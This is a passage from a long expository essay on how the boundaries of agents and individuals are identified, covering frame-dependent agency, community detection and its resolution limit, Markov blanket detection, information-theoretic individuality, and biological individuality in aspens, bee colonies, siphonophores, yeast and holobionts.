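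Finding the ideal map also poses a problem. To know which obstacles you can safely ignore, you would first have to consider all of them, which is more work than planning with the full maze. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026) propose in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* that people start with an almost empty map, imagine moving through the maze, add an obstacle only when they are about to run into it, and may forget it once they are past.

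In the two experiments where people uncovered obstacles with the mouse, the predictions of Chen and colleagues' model correlated with what people did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the older model. For one of the memory experiments, the two models did about equally well. If the newer model is right, a goal influences which boundaries a person uses but doesn't determine them, so two people with the same goal in the same maze could end up with different maps. Suppose two routes look equally good at first, but a wall blocks one of them further on. Someone who tried the blocked route first would notice the wall, while someone who started with the other might never represent it.

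### Does an agent have an edge of its own?

The view that boundaries depend on the observer's purposes has a more radical version, which applies to agents themselves. In it, whether Clara or a thermostat is an agent at all depends on choices that the observer makes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, argue for this using a common definition of agency with four conditions. An agent must be separate from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to what it encounters. They argue that to check each condition, you have to make a commitment that the system doesn't make for you:

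- **A boundary.** If somebody is using a stick, you could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. For a learning program, you could include the whole neural network or only its last few layers.
- **A set of causal variables.** In some cases, one reasonable choice of variables identifies an agent and another finds none.
- **A test for real goals.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C behaves as if 20°C were its goal, and a rock behaves as if it were trying to roll downhill. Something has to rule out the silly cases.
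- **A standard for adaptation.** A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if you count any change in its output, but not if you require its rule to change.

Abel and colleagues call these four commitments together a *reference frame*. They consider choosing a frame by how useful it is for prediction or explanation, the idea behind Dennett's intentional stance, but leave the question open. They also say their argument is purely philosophical and still needs a formal proof.

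The argument shows that the definition alone leaves some choices open, but not that all the choices are equally good. If Tom taps his way down a dark corridor with a stick, information about the floor reaches him through the stick. If he carries the stick under his arm, very little does. There is a physical reason to include the stick inside the boundary in the first case and leave it out in the second, and any observer could measure the difference.

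Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this view makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". They propose a test that they hope will avoid the problem. You feed a varying signal into a system and plot its output against its input:

1. A simple thermostat switches between two fixed responses, so the plot shows two fixed lines.
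2. A system with memory produces a loop, because its response also depends on earlier inputs, but it keeps retracing the same loop.
3. A system that changes its own rules produces a loop that gradually shifts.

Kagan and colleagues argue that only systems of the third kind can be agents, although not all of them are. The test is useful because two laboratories could run it and compare plots. But the result still depends on the frame, because somebody has to choose what counts as the input, the output and the system. Their third example is an electronic device that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. If you treat the sensitivity as part of the device's internal state, the equations for the whole device never change, and it looks like a system of the second kind. Kagan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why the device with simple memory belongs in the second group.

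Depending on a frame also doesn't make something a matter of opinion. The speed of a train depends on whether you measure it from the platform or from another train, but physicists have a formula that lets each observer work out the other's answer. Nobody has yet supplied one for agency, so the comparison with physics still rests on the hope that one exists.

### What would count as evidence

A formal proof that reasonable frames give conflicting answers would strengthen Abel and colleagues' case, while a method that found the same agents without anyone choosing a boundary or a set of variables would weaken it. Kagan and colleagues use input–output plots as their evidence. A system whose rule never changes in response to its own activity fails their test, regardless of what people find it useful to call it.

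Wentworth has said it would count against his view of abstractions in general if capable, general agents shared a world but used unrelated concepts, or concepts that formed a continuous range. As evidence for the view, Harwood asks for an abstraction that survives changes in sensors, constraints and goals. He says that if he were feeling combative, he would offer to build a system that lacked whatever abstraction someone showed him. He would also be interested in a theorem that agents can achieve their goals only by using a particular set of abstractions. Alex Altair, who discussed the question with him, suggested measuring how quickly an agent's concepts change as its goal changes. The abstractions would be natural in a useful sense if small changes in the goal hardly affected them and only an enormously different goal replaced them.

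Another test is to give one agent in the pixel game more and more goals on the same board. With A's and B's goals together, it needs four regions. Each further goal that divides the pixels at random will split most of the regions again, and a dozen such goals would usually separate every pixel from every other. On this board, a more general agent would end up with single pixels rather than any natural set of larger units. On the board with hidden wires, it would never need more than two units to control the colours, however many goals it had. Natural boundaries should therefore be the places where adding goals stops producing finer divisions.

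Clara's body would pass this test for any goal that involves where she is, because all its parts go to school or stay at home together. It would fail if the goals included a surgeon's, because a surgeon needs to operate on some parts and leave others alone.

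## What boundary-finding methods return at different resolutions

Nobody could test every possible goal on a real body, but researchers can do something similar by running a boundary-finding algorithm at different resolutions. They give it measurements with no boundaries marked, then vary the resolution to see which divisions stay in the same place.

### Thirty households around a lake

Suppose 30 households of five people live around a lake. Within each household, everybody phones everybody else. One member also phones someone in the house on the left, and another phones someone in the house on the right. An algorithm given only a list of who phones whom ought to find 30 groups.

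The most widely used score for a grouping is *modularity*. It compares the links inside each group with the number you would expect if somebody rewired the network at random but left each person with as many links as before:

Q = sum over all groups of [ l / L − γ (d / 2L)² ]

Here l is the number of links inside a group, d is the number of link ends its members have, and L is the number of links in the whole network. The resolution setting γ is 1 in the original formula, and raising it favours smaller groups. Around the lake, each household has 10 internal links and 22 link ends, and the whole network has 330 links.

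| Grouping | Share of links inside groups | Share expected by chance | Modularity at γ = 1 | Settings at which it scores best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 single households | 0.909 | 0.033 | 0.876 | 1.36 to about 31 |
| 15 pairs | 0.955 | 0.067 | 0.888 | 0.45 to 1.36 |
| 10 groups of three | 0.970 | 0.100 | 0.870 | 0.23 to 0.45 |

In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy used the same network, with abstract nodes in place of people, to show that modularity can miss even obvious groups. At the standard setting, grouping the households in pairs gives a higher modularity than keeping each one separate. Random rewiring would put an average of 22 × 22 / 660 ≈ 0.733 links between two neighbouring households. They have one, so merging them raises modularity. Keeping them separate requires γ times the expected number to exceed one, which happens when γ is above 1 / 0.733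 ≈ 1.36.

The expected number also depends on people who live far away. With only 20 households around the lake, it would be 1.1, and the households would stay separate. If ten more households moved in on the far shore, the algorithm would start to merge neighbours on the near shore, even though none of them had changed whom they phone. The merged pairs come from the formula, though someone who believed that the world fixes the boundaries might mistake them for a discovery.

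### Telling a boundary from a setting

Sweeping the setting γ shows that the households stay whole over about a 23-fold rise, whereas the pairs last for only a threefold rise. *Post-Processing Partitions to Identify Domains of Modularity Optimization* (2017) presents an algorithm that automates this comparison. It takes a large collection of candidate groupings, finds the range of settings over which each one scores best, and discards those that never do. In the paper's examples, this cut the number of groupings by a factor of between 20 and 1,785.

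A wide range can also correspond to something physical. *Significant Scales in Community Structure* (2013) examines a different score, which compares the density of links in each group with a fixed threshold. If one grouping scores best at every threshold from a low value to a high one, the density of links is at least the high value within each group and at most the low value between groups. Around the lake, every possible link within a household exists, but only 1 in 25 of those between neighbours does. Single households therefore score best at every threshold from 0.04 to 1, whether there are 30 households or 30,000. The width of this range measures how sharply the density of links drops at the edge of a household, but there is still no way to know in advance which threshold to use.

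*Random Walks, Markov Processes and the Multiscale Modular Organization of Complex Networks* (2015) tests groupings for more than persistence across settings. Its method, *Markov stability*, follows a random walker around a network and looks for groups in which the walker lingers. Longer walks reveal larger groups. A robust grouping should last over a long range of walking times, survive small changes to the network, and come out the same wherever the search starts. The pairs around the lake fail the last test because neighbours in a ring can be paired up in two equally good ways. On an artificial network built from 12 communities, the method found 12 groups over a long range of walking times. When the researchers reshuffled the links but kept the number of links at each node, no robust grouping remained.

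Real data can fail such tests. *Semantic Communities and Boundary-Spanning Lyrics in K-pop* (2026) required a plateau to have the same number of groups at three or more consecutive scales, with little change in membership between scales or between repeated runs. Its network of song lyrics met these criteria only at coarse scales, where it had two groups. The study still used a division into 21 groups as a practical summary, but didn't treat their precise boundaries as confirmed.

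Better algorithms reduce the problem but don't remove it. On a ring of 24 cliques, the method in *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) first merged several cliques, then separated them correctly at its second level. In *Scaled Null-Adjusted Persistence*, Avellone, Bartesaghi and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise between modularity and a score that favours smaller groups. Their compromise did best or tied for best on artificial networks wherever the true groups were detectable. But *Robust Markov stability for community detection* (2025) points out that choosing how long the random walker should walk is as hard as choosing γ.

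### A map of Britain from telephone calls

Ratti, Sobolevsky and colleagues (2010), in *Redrawing the Map of Great Britain from a Network of Human Interactions*, applied modularity to records of 12 billion landline calls from a single month. They divided Great Britain into 3,042 squares, each 9.5 kilometres across, and added up the call time between every pair of squares. The algorithm used these totals but not the squares' locations.

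The method still produced regions that were mostly in one piece. London and Scotland appeared after two rounds. The full search gave 23 groups, with some stray squares that further adjustment attached to their neighbours. Ratti and colleagues also compared the results of several modularity algorithms. The edges moved somewhat, but 11 cores containing 85% of the population always stayed separate.

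On average, about 80% of squares fell within the telephone region that best matched their official one. The main exceptions were Wales, which joined regions dominated by cities in the English West Midlands, and to a lesser extent Yorkshire, which joined the East Midlands. A new region also appeared west of London, where earlier research had found a cluster of high-tech businesses. The match with a map of English dialects was much worse, at about 25%.

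Ratti and colleagues think that administrative boundaries and patterns of contact have shaped each other for centuries, so this agreement isn't independent evidence for the official boundaries. They also knew about the resolution limit, but it didn't worry them because they wanted regions about as large as the official ones. Because this goal helped set the scale, the match in location is more informative than the match in number. In the original network of 85.8 million links between phone lines, Fortunato and Barthélemy's formula implies that modularity could miss groups with fewer than about 6,500 internal links, so a family would be far too small for this kind of search.

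Physical evidence supports some of the edges, though. The telephone boundaries cross areas about half as densely populated as those along the official boundaries, and they cut fewer ties. Calls within Scotland make up 76.7% of its call time, compared with 37% in a random network.

*Mapping the cultural divides of England and Wales* objects that a month of calls can't show whether the regions are long-standing. This is fair, because Ratti and colleagues tested the map on subsamples of the calls, which doesn't make the record longer. The general result has held up elsewhere. In *Delineating Geographical Regions with Networks of Human Interactions*, Sobolevsky, Szell and colleagues (2013) found cohesive regions that resembled existing political ones in seven countries, including France, Saudi Arabia and Ivory Coast.

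*Evidence That Calls-Based and Mobility Networks Are Isomorphic* (Coscia and Hausmann, 2015) also bears on the view that sensors determine boundaries. It compared whom people in Colombia called with where their phones travelled. Travel fell off faster with distance than calls did, but once the researchers allowed for this, the two networks were virtually indistinguishable. Both networks came from the same phone records, so a comparison with marriages or bank transfers, for example, would be a harder test.

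### Blankets made of blankets

Modularity needs a list of links, but bodies and brains consist of quantities that change over time. The neuroscientist Karl Friston looks for Markov blankets in these changes. His *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (2019) describes the world as blankets within blankets, from planets through cities and brains to cells. No scale is special in itself, and the scale that matters depends on what you are studying.

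Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2020), in *Parcels and particles*, turned this idea into a procedure:

1. Estimate how strongly each variable affects how the others change, and drop the connections that the data don't support.
2. Take a densely connected variable as the inside of a new "particle".
3. Add its Markov blanket, which consists of the variables that affect it, the variables it affects, and any others that affect those.
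4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every variable belongs to a particle.
5. Discard the insides and summarize each blanket by its slowest patterns of change. These patterns are the variables for the next level, so return to step 2.

This procedure resembles renormalization, with blankets in place of blocks of spins. Friston and colleagues tried it on brain scans of one person watching moving dots. It grouped 1,024 small patches of brain into 57 particles, then five, then one. The 57 roughly matched the areas that anatomists distinguish by cell type, and the five roughly matched the lobes of the brain. Activity took about a second to fade in the original patches and about ten seconds at the last level.

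The slowing was inevitable, because step 5 keeps only slow patterns. The resemblance to anatomy is more interesting, because the procedure used no map of the lobes. But Friston and colleagues had ruled out connections longer than 32 millimetres, except those between matching places in the two halves of the brain, which made compact regions more likely. They also chose how many variables to put inside each particle, which sets the resolution.

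A different method, modularity, gives some independent reason to expect stable groups in the brain. *The modular organization of human anatomical brain networks* (2016) applied it to the brain's wiring at nine settings of γ. The groups at every setting were far more similar to those at the preferred setting than expected by chance, although they could still differ in detail.

### Boundaries that move

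Fixed groups of variables suit brain regions better than flames, which move through fuel and leave it behind. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, designed an algorithm for objects like flames. It labels every small part of a system as inside an object, on its boundary or in its environment. The labels can change from moment to moment, but a part can't go from inside the object to its environment without passing through the boundary.

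That rule alone leaves far too many options, because almost any piece of a system has some blanket around it. Beck and Ramstead therefore prefer the labels that give the simplest account of how the whole system changes. They tried the algorithm on four simulations:

- **Newton's cradle.** This desk toy has five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide. An older method, which used fixed blankets, always picked out an object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labelled whichever balls were swinging as the object. Its second most common answer treated the balls swinging on one side as the object, those swinging on the other as the environment, and the still ones as the boundary.
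- **A burning fuse.** The object was the flame, with boundaries at the front and back of the burning zone. Some runs instead picked out the burnt fuse behind it, but these answers scored worse.
- **The Lorenz attractor.** A single point moves chaotically around two loops. The algorithm called it "object" on one loop, "environment" on the other and "boundary" in between.
- **An artificial cell.** Simulated particles formed a nucleus and a membrane. The algorithm found five objects: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus.

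Beck and Ramstead say both answers for the cradle match the ways people tend to see it. The result for the artificial cell is less reassuring for anyone hoping to identify persons this way, because the algorithm counted the membrane as a different object after it changed shape. If the algorithm treated people similarly, it might count Clara at three and Clara at ten as two objects.

The user also has to make several choices. For the cell, Beck and Ramstead allowed up to 11 objects and summarized the inside of each with two numbers and its boundary with another two. They also set the number of "roles", or different ways that parts with the same label can behave, and assumed that the summaries change according to linear equations. They ran each simulation at least ten times and reported the run with the best score. They say this version sorts systems sensibly but can't be relied on for prediction.

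Within those limits, the algorithm finds its own boundaries. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies it to product design, notes that it returns whichever blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean or do. A fair test of natural boundaries requires this lack of guidance, but a plan to protect people would need a way to tell which blankets were people.

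### Is a blanket a physical edge?

Markov blankets began as a way to simplify calculations in statistical models. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues object that researchers who follow Friston often treat this modelling device as a physical edge, like a membrane. Finding a blanket in real data requires substantial modelling decisions, and many systems appear to have several blankets.

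Beck and Ramstead concede much of this. They claim only that good labels help with prediction and compress the data, not that the labels have any metaphysical significance. This is close to Wallace's view that large-scale objects are real patterns. It's a reasonable position, but it means that a blanket alone doesn't prove that an object is there.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, add that blankets can't show which systems produce their own boundaries. Pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit the same kind of statistical description, but only some of them rebuild the boundary that keeps them going. Unlike a fence, which somebody has to mend, Clara's skin heals itself.

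Blankets may also be harder to find than Friston's early work implied. It assumed that if the inside and the outside affect each other only through a boundary, knowing the boundary's present state makes them independent. Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, using a pair of linked chaotic systems and a network of six spins. When the spins influenced each other equally in both directions, the network settled into equilibrium and the blanket was perfect. When the influences were unequal, the inside and outside remained dependent even given the boundary's state, and this dependence tended to grow as the network moved further from equilibrium. The chaotic pair had no true blanket either, although an earlier study had found one by approximating the system with bell curves. These results matter for bodies because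 living things are far from equilibrium.

The family's house shows how such a leak can happen. Suppose it rained an hour ago, and the street and the umbrella in the kitchen are still wet. The doors are now shut, and you can't learn about the rain from their present state, so looking at the umbrella would still help you predict the puddles. A complete record of what had passed through the doors would stop the leak, because it would include the wet umbrella.

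Defenders of blankets also switch from single moments to whole histories. Beck and Ramstead argue that a blanket over histories is guaranteed whenever the inside and outside don't directly influence each other. Aguilera and colleagues tested only the older version, which concerns single moments. They mention a suggestion that blankets become common in systems with many more variables, but call it speculation. The reply about histories seems sound to me, although an observer would need a much longer record to use such a blanket.

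Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argues that agents' boundaries aren't Markov blankets because a blanket is a fixed set of variables, while agents move. Suppose the variables describe what is in each cubic metre of the town. No fixed set of them surrounds Clara both if she goes to school and if she stays at home with a cold. Demski later made an exception for blankets that aren't based on a causal diagram. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm avoids the problem by letting variables' labels change, so it can follow a flame along a fuse, but the observer then has to infer where the boundary is as well as what crosses it.

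### Individuals by degree

Another approach looks for things that predict their own future, whether or not they have an edge. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, wanted a method that visitors to an unfamiliar planet could use without knowing what its life looked like. They divide the variables into a system S and an environment E, and measure three quantities, where the prime again marks the next moment:

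- *Organismal individuality*, I(S′; S), is how much the system's present state tells you about its next one.
- *Colonial individuality*, I(S′; S | E), is how much the system's present state adds if you already know the environment.
- *Environmental determination*, I(S′; E | S), is how much the environment adds if you already know the system.

The organismal and colonial scores can differ. Suppose somebody tosses a coin each minute to decide whether to press a button that toggles a lamp. Knowing whether the lamp is on now doesn't help you predict whether it will be on next, but if you also know whether the button is being pressed, you can predict it with certainty. The lamp's organismal score is therefore zero and its colonial score is one bit. Krakauer and colleagues associate high colonial scores with microbes that regulate themselves through constant exchange with their surroundings.

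As with Critch's measure of leaks, a cell, a body and a household can all score well at once, because each defines a different system and environment. Scores also come in degrees, so one thing can be more of an individual than another. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is over a million for 20 variables.

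The boundaries a method finds can depend on how often you observe the system. Suppose Ruth and Tom each toss a coin to decide whether to work at home on the first day. Every day after that, each does what the other did the day before.

| Time between observations | What Tom's state tells you about his next one | What Ruth's state adds | What the couple's state tells you about their next one, per person |
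|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two days | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

An observer who checks every day has good reason to treat the couple as a unit, but one who checks every other day can predict each person perfectly from that person's own past and gains nothing by combining them. In an earlier version of the theory, Krakauer and colleagues (2014) warned that the choice of time scale would be critical. They hoped that the search for individuals would itself reveal which scales to use.

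The earlier version also suggested enlarging a system until further additions stopped improving how well it predicted itself. But the organismal and colonial scores never fall as a system grows, so adding a neighbour with regular habits to the couple would raise the total even if the neighbour had never met them. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that precise boundaries would require a penalty for size, which somebody would have to choose.

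Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, adjusted the scores for group size and applied them to simulated species that evolve together. They ran 10,000 simulations at each mutation rate. At rates up to 0.03, groups of five or six species scored highest. At 0.04, groups of three scored highest, and at 0.042 and 0.045, single species did. Above about 0.05, no stable populations survived.

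The measure, the data and the time scale stayed the same, so the best unit changed because the simulated world did. This supports the view that boundaries depend partly on the world, but not the view that individuals have a single right size. The simulation left out most of what holds a real organism together, such as membranes, immune systems and shared descent.

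## Whether biology has one level of individual

Real organisms have the membranes, immune systems and shared descent that those simulated species lacked, but biologists still disagree about where one organism stops and another starts. Biologists live in the same world, use the same microscopes and gene sequencers, and have broadly the same aims, so their disagreement is some reason to doubt that much more varied observers would agree.

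Clarke (2010), in *The Problem of Biological Individuality*, collects 13 properties that biologists and philosophers have used to define an individual. She leaves out the popular idea that an individual is anything with well-organized parts, because "pretty much everything is organized, in some sense", including the pit crew at a motor race. Most of the 13 fall under four headings:

- **Natural selection.** An individual is a unit that reproduces and can have more or fewer offspring than its rivals. Stricter versions require it to start from a single cell or a few cells, which biologists call a *bottleneck*, or to have some parts that reproduce and others that don't.
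- **Physiology.** An individual is a connected body that keeps itself going.
- **Immune recognition.** An individual includes everything that its immune system tolerates and excludes what it attacks.
- **Low internal conflict.** An individual is a group of parts that cooperate closely and rarely work against one another.

### Four cases

A human passes all these tests, but the other three cases are harder. The trunks in a grove of aspens share nutrients through their roots and send out underground runners that grow up into new trunks, although they look like separate trees. A honeybee colony has a queen who lays nearly all the eggs, tens of thousands of workers who almost never reproduce, and a few hundred males. The Portuguese man o' war, which belongs to a group called siphonophores, looks like a jellyfish. It grows from one fertilized egg, but the embryo divides into several small bodies,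 or *zooids*, which stay attached and do different jobs. Each zooid has its own nervous system.

Clarke tested a puppy instead of a human because dogs share all the features biologists have traditionally used to identify human individuals. The first four rows below simplify her verdicts. The last row applies a definition from the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann, who look for high cooperation and low conflict.

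| Test | Human | Aspen clone | Honeybee colony | Man o' war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from a bottleneck | Yes | Only if it grew from a seed | Yes, on a loose definition | Yes |
| Some parts reproduce, others don't | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One connected body | Yes, after birth | Often not, because old roots decay | No | Yes |
| Immune recognition | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| High cooperation, low conflict | Yes | Little conflict, some cooperation | Yes | Yes |

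The immune test gives no clear result for the aspens because their defences rely on airborne chemicals, which any nearby plant can respond to, whether or not it belongs to the clone. Bees recognize members of their own colony and clear foreign matter out of the hive, which may or may not count as an immune response.

The man o' war passes every test in the table, yet biologists usually call it a colony. Their main reason is ancestry, since each zooid corresponds to a whole animal in related species that live alone. Clarke replies that if ancestry determined what counts as an individual, each human cell would count too, because its distant ancestors also lived alone.

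For the aspens, the disagreement affects what biologists count. Godfrey-Smith (2018) explains in *Philosophy of Biology* that some biologists regard the spread of a clone as growth, because the new trunks have the same genes as the old ones. Suppose one clone spreads from 10 trunks to 100 but produces no seedlings, while another spreads from 10 to 20 and produces two seedlings that survive. The first clone has done much better if each trunk is an individual, but if each clone is an individual, the first has had no offspring and the second has had two. Clarke points out that biologists who use different definitions will therefore make different predictions about evolution, which can't all be right.

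### How separate reproducers come to reproduce as one

The difficult cases exist partly because larger individuals evolved from smaller ones. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) proposed that some organisms became more complex through a series of changes in how life stores and transmits information. In many of these transitions, things that could once reproduce separately could later reproduce only as parts of something larger. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes that critics found the original list of eight transitions too mixed. The origin of human language, for example, didn't turn groups of people into larger organisms. Researchers have since focused on transitions that add a new level of individual.

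*Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) discusses three standard examples of major transitions. In the first, one cell engulfed another, and their descendants became the complex cells of animals and plants. Later, some of these cells stayed together after dividing and formed bodies. Some insects then formed colonies with a permanent worker caste. The first transition joined unrelated partners, while the other two joined relatives.

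Relatives can gain by helping one another reproduce. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a helper that gives up offspring of its own to raise siblings if:

b × r(siblings) > c × r(offspring)

Here b is the number of extra siblings it raises, c is the number of offspring it gives up, and r measures how closely it is related to each. In a body that grew from one cell, r is 1 on both sides, apart from new mutations. A liver cell in Tom's body will leave no descendants in the next generation, but it has the same genome as the cells that make his sperm, so helping those cells reproduce passes on its own genes.

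Where interests differ, several mechanisms reduce the conflict:

- A body that starts from a single cell begins with almost no genetic differences among its cells.
- Mitochondria, the descendants of that engulfed cell, usually come from only one parent, so two unrelated sets don't compete inside the offspring.
- When an animal makes eggs or sperm, each of its two copies of a gene normally has an equal chance of being in any one of them.
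- Honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers have laid.

Francis Ratnieks (1988), in *Reproductive Harmony via Mutual Policing by Workers in Eusocial Hymenoptera*, worked out why egg-eating can evolve. Male bees hatch from unfertilized eggs, so a worker can have sons without mating. Her relatedness to her own sons is 1/2, and her relatedness to the queen's sons is 1/4. If the queen has mated equally with k males, the worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is:

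1/8 + 1/(4k)

If the queen mates with one male, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 0.375, so she is more closely related to these nephews than to her brothers. If the queen mates with ten males, it falls to 0.15, which is lower than her relatedness to her brothers. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so each worker passes on more of her genes if the colony raises the queen's sons instead of other workers' sons. Almost all the males in a colony are in fact the queen's sons.

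Biologists disagree about how much such policing matters to the transitions. Jacobus Boomsma argues that conflict played almost no part in their origins. In a family with two lifelong parents, r is 1/2 for both siblings and offspring, so the two sides of Hamilton's rule balance as they do in a clone. Bourke agrees about the first bodies, although he notes that their cells had already inherited solutions to earlier conflicts. He disagrees about colonies, because family members' interests can diverge when one of them has to replace the queen. With ordinary inheritance from two parents, a daughter who takes over raises her own offspring, with a relatedness of 1/2, but if her sister takes over, the daughter raises nieces and nephews, with a relatedness of only 1/4, whereas in a clone relatedness would be 1 in both cases.

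### Yeast that evolved into clusters

Researchers have watched the early stages of something similar to these ancient transitions in a laboratory. In *Experimental Evolution of Multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) grew ten populations of single-celled brewer's yeast in shaken tubes. Once a day they let the yeast settle for 45 minutes and transferred only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to a fresh tube. After the first week, they replaced the wait with a few seconds in a centrifuge. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days all ten populations contained snowflake-shaped clusters, which form because new cells stay attached to their mother cells after division.

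In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) continued with snowflake yeast for 600 daily rounds, or about 3,000 generations. In the populations that grew without oxygen, the average cluster radius rose from 16 to 434 micrometres, a 20,000-fold increase in volume, which made the clusters visible to the naked eye. The clusters also became about 10,000 times tougher, as their cells grew longer and their branches tangled together. Populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic.

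Under these conditions, a cell's chance of reaching the next tube depended largely on the size of its cluster. The clusters also reproduce when branches break off and grow. In a simple snowflake, all the cells in a broken branch descend from the cell at its base, which creates a genetic bottleneck.

By other criteria, the clusters are hardly individuals. They have no immune system, and a single detached cell can still reproduce alone and start a new cluster. If early bodies evolved in a similar way, they too would have met some criteria long before others. The surroundings can also determine which unit matters. If the researchers had kept the top of each tube, they would have favoured single cells.

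### Are people and their microbes one organism?

The bacteria in Tom's gut pose a different problem, because they have lived in his body for years but do not descend from the fertilized egg that became Tom. Biologists call a host and its microbes a *holobiont*, and their combined genes a *hologenome*.

The human share of a body depends on whether you measure it by mass or by number of cells, and on which cells you count. *Revised Estimates for the Number of Human and Bacteria Cells in the Body* (Sender, Fuchs and Milo, 2016) estimates that a young man weighing 70 kilograms has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells. The bacteria weigh only about 0.2 kilograms, so he is more than 99% human by mass but 44% human by number of cells. About 84% of his own cells are red blood cells, which have no nucleus. If you count only human cells with a nucleus, the bacteria outnumber them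 by roughly ten to one. A cell-by-cell search for Tom's genome would therefore miss most of his own cells as well as his bacteria, which complicates using his genome to find his boundary.

Gilbert, Sapp and Tauber (2012), in *A Symbiotic View of Life*, argue that microbes undermine all the usual definitions of an animal individual. The bobtail squid, for example, needs luminous bacteria from the sea to finish developing its light organ. Mice raised without microbes develop abnormal blood vessels in the gut and a weak immune system. The immune system tolerates many microbes and needs some of them to develop properly, so it can't simply separate an animal from everything foreign. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that "we are all lichens", comparing animals to the partnership between a fungus and algae or bacteria that makes up a lichen.

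In *Host Biology in Light of the Microbiome*, Bordenstein and Theis (2015) explain how a holobiont, a host together with its microbes, could evolve. They suggest that a microbe in a holobiont is like a gene in a genome. Either can be helpful, harmful or neutral, and a change in either can affect the host and pass to its offspring. A host can gain or lose microbes much faster than its own genes change. They don't claim that every microbe matters or that selection always acts on the whole holobiont.

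The main objection, made by Moran and Sloan (2015) in *The Hologenome Concept: Helpful or Hollow?*, is that a host and its microbes can evolve as a unit only if their lineages stay together. If Tom has unusually useful bacteria but Clara gets hers from other people and her food, she won't inherit his advantage along with his genes. Moran and Sloan add that related species can have similar microbes without inheriting them, because similar guts let similar bacteria grow.

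Aphids come much closer to meeting this condition. They feed on plant sap, which contains too few of the amino acids they need, and bacteria called *Buchnera* make the rest inside special cells in the aphid's body. A mother passes the bacteria to her young before they are born or she lays her eggs. The two lineages have stayed together for well over a hundred million years. *Buchnera* has lost most of its ancestors' genes and can't live outside aphids, and aphids without it can barely reproduce.

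Human gut bacteria pass less reliably from mother to child. Valles-Colomer, Blanco-Míguez and colleagues (2023), in *The person-to-person transmission landscape of the gut and oral microbiomes*, compared bacterial strains in thousands of people. When a mother and infant had the same species, they had the same strain about half the time. If half the strains passed from mother to child in every generation and the rest came from elsewhere, only about one in a thousand would remain in the family line after ten generations. Some groups of gut bacteria have family trees that match those of humans and other apes over millions of years, but that could happen even if the bacteria spread among people generally, not just within families.

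People who live together also share strains, at typical rates of 12% for gut bacteria and 32% for mouth bacteria. So an observer who looked only at bacteria might have reason to group Ruth and Tom as a household.

Douglas and Werren (2016) argue in *Holes in the Hologenome* that it is more useful to treat a host and its microbes as an ecological community, with partners that range from helpful to harmful. They point out that even microbes inherited faithfully may not cooperate with their host. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium common in insects, passes from mothers to their eggs, and some strains kill the sons, which can't transmit it.

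These objections are strong against the human holobiont as a unit of natural selection, but weaker against it as a unit of physiology. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* notes that Queller and Strassmann's definition does not mention how the parts are inherited. Tom and the bacteria that help him digest food could therefore count as one organism by the standard of cooperation, but not by that of inheritance. The aphid and *Buchnera* have a good claim to be one organism by both standards.

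### A self as large as its goals

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, the biologist Michael Levin (2019) defines a self as a set of parts that work towards the same goal, a definition that doesn't depend on genes or inheritance. A goal in this sense doesn't require awareness, and even a thermostat has one. A self's *cognitive boundary* extends to the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and tries to affect. A tick's boundary extends only to its immediate surroundings, while a person can work for decades towards something on the other side of the world.

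Levin draws much of his evidence from developing animals. When researchers produced tadpoles with facial organs in the wrong places, the eyes and jaws moved along unusual paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog's face. No single cell has information about a whole face, so Levin attributes the goal of forming one to the group of cells. Cells coordinate partly by exchanging electrical signals through channels between neighbours.

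Levin explains cancer as a loss of this coordination. A cell cut off from its neighbours' signals stops maintaining the body and maintains only itself, so its self shrinks to a single cell. In experiments he cites, changing the voltage of certain cells made pigment cells spread like a cancer in genetically normal tadpoles. The opposite change could prevent human cancer genes from causing tumours.

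The experiments support the claim that electrical signals help control growth, but a biologist could accept that without talking about selves. DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that the same behaviour fits too many possible goals. If a stem cell fails to specialize and dies, nothing in its behaviour shows whether its goal was to specialize or to die. Animals also reliably die, whatever state they start in, but few people would call death their goal. DiFrisco and Gawne think natural selection explains apparent goals well enough, except in animals that can picture what they want. Philip Ball, in *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, objects that their target is too broad.

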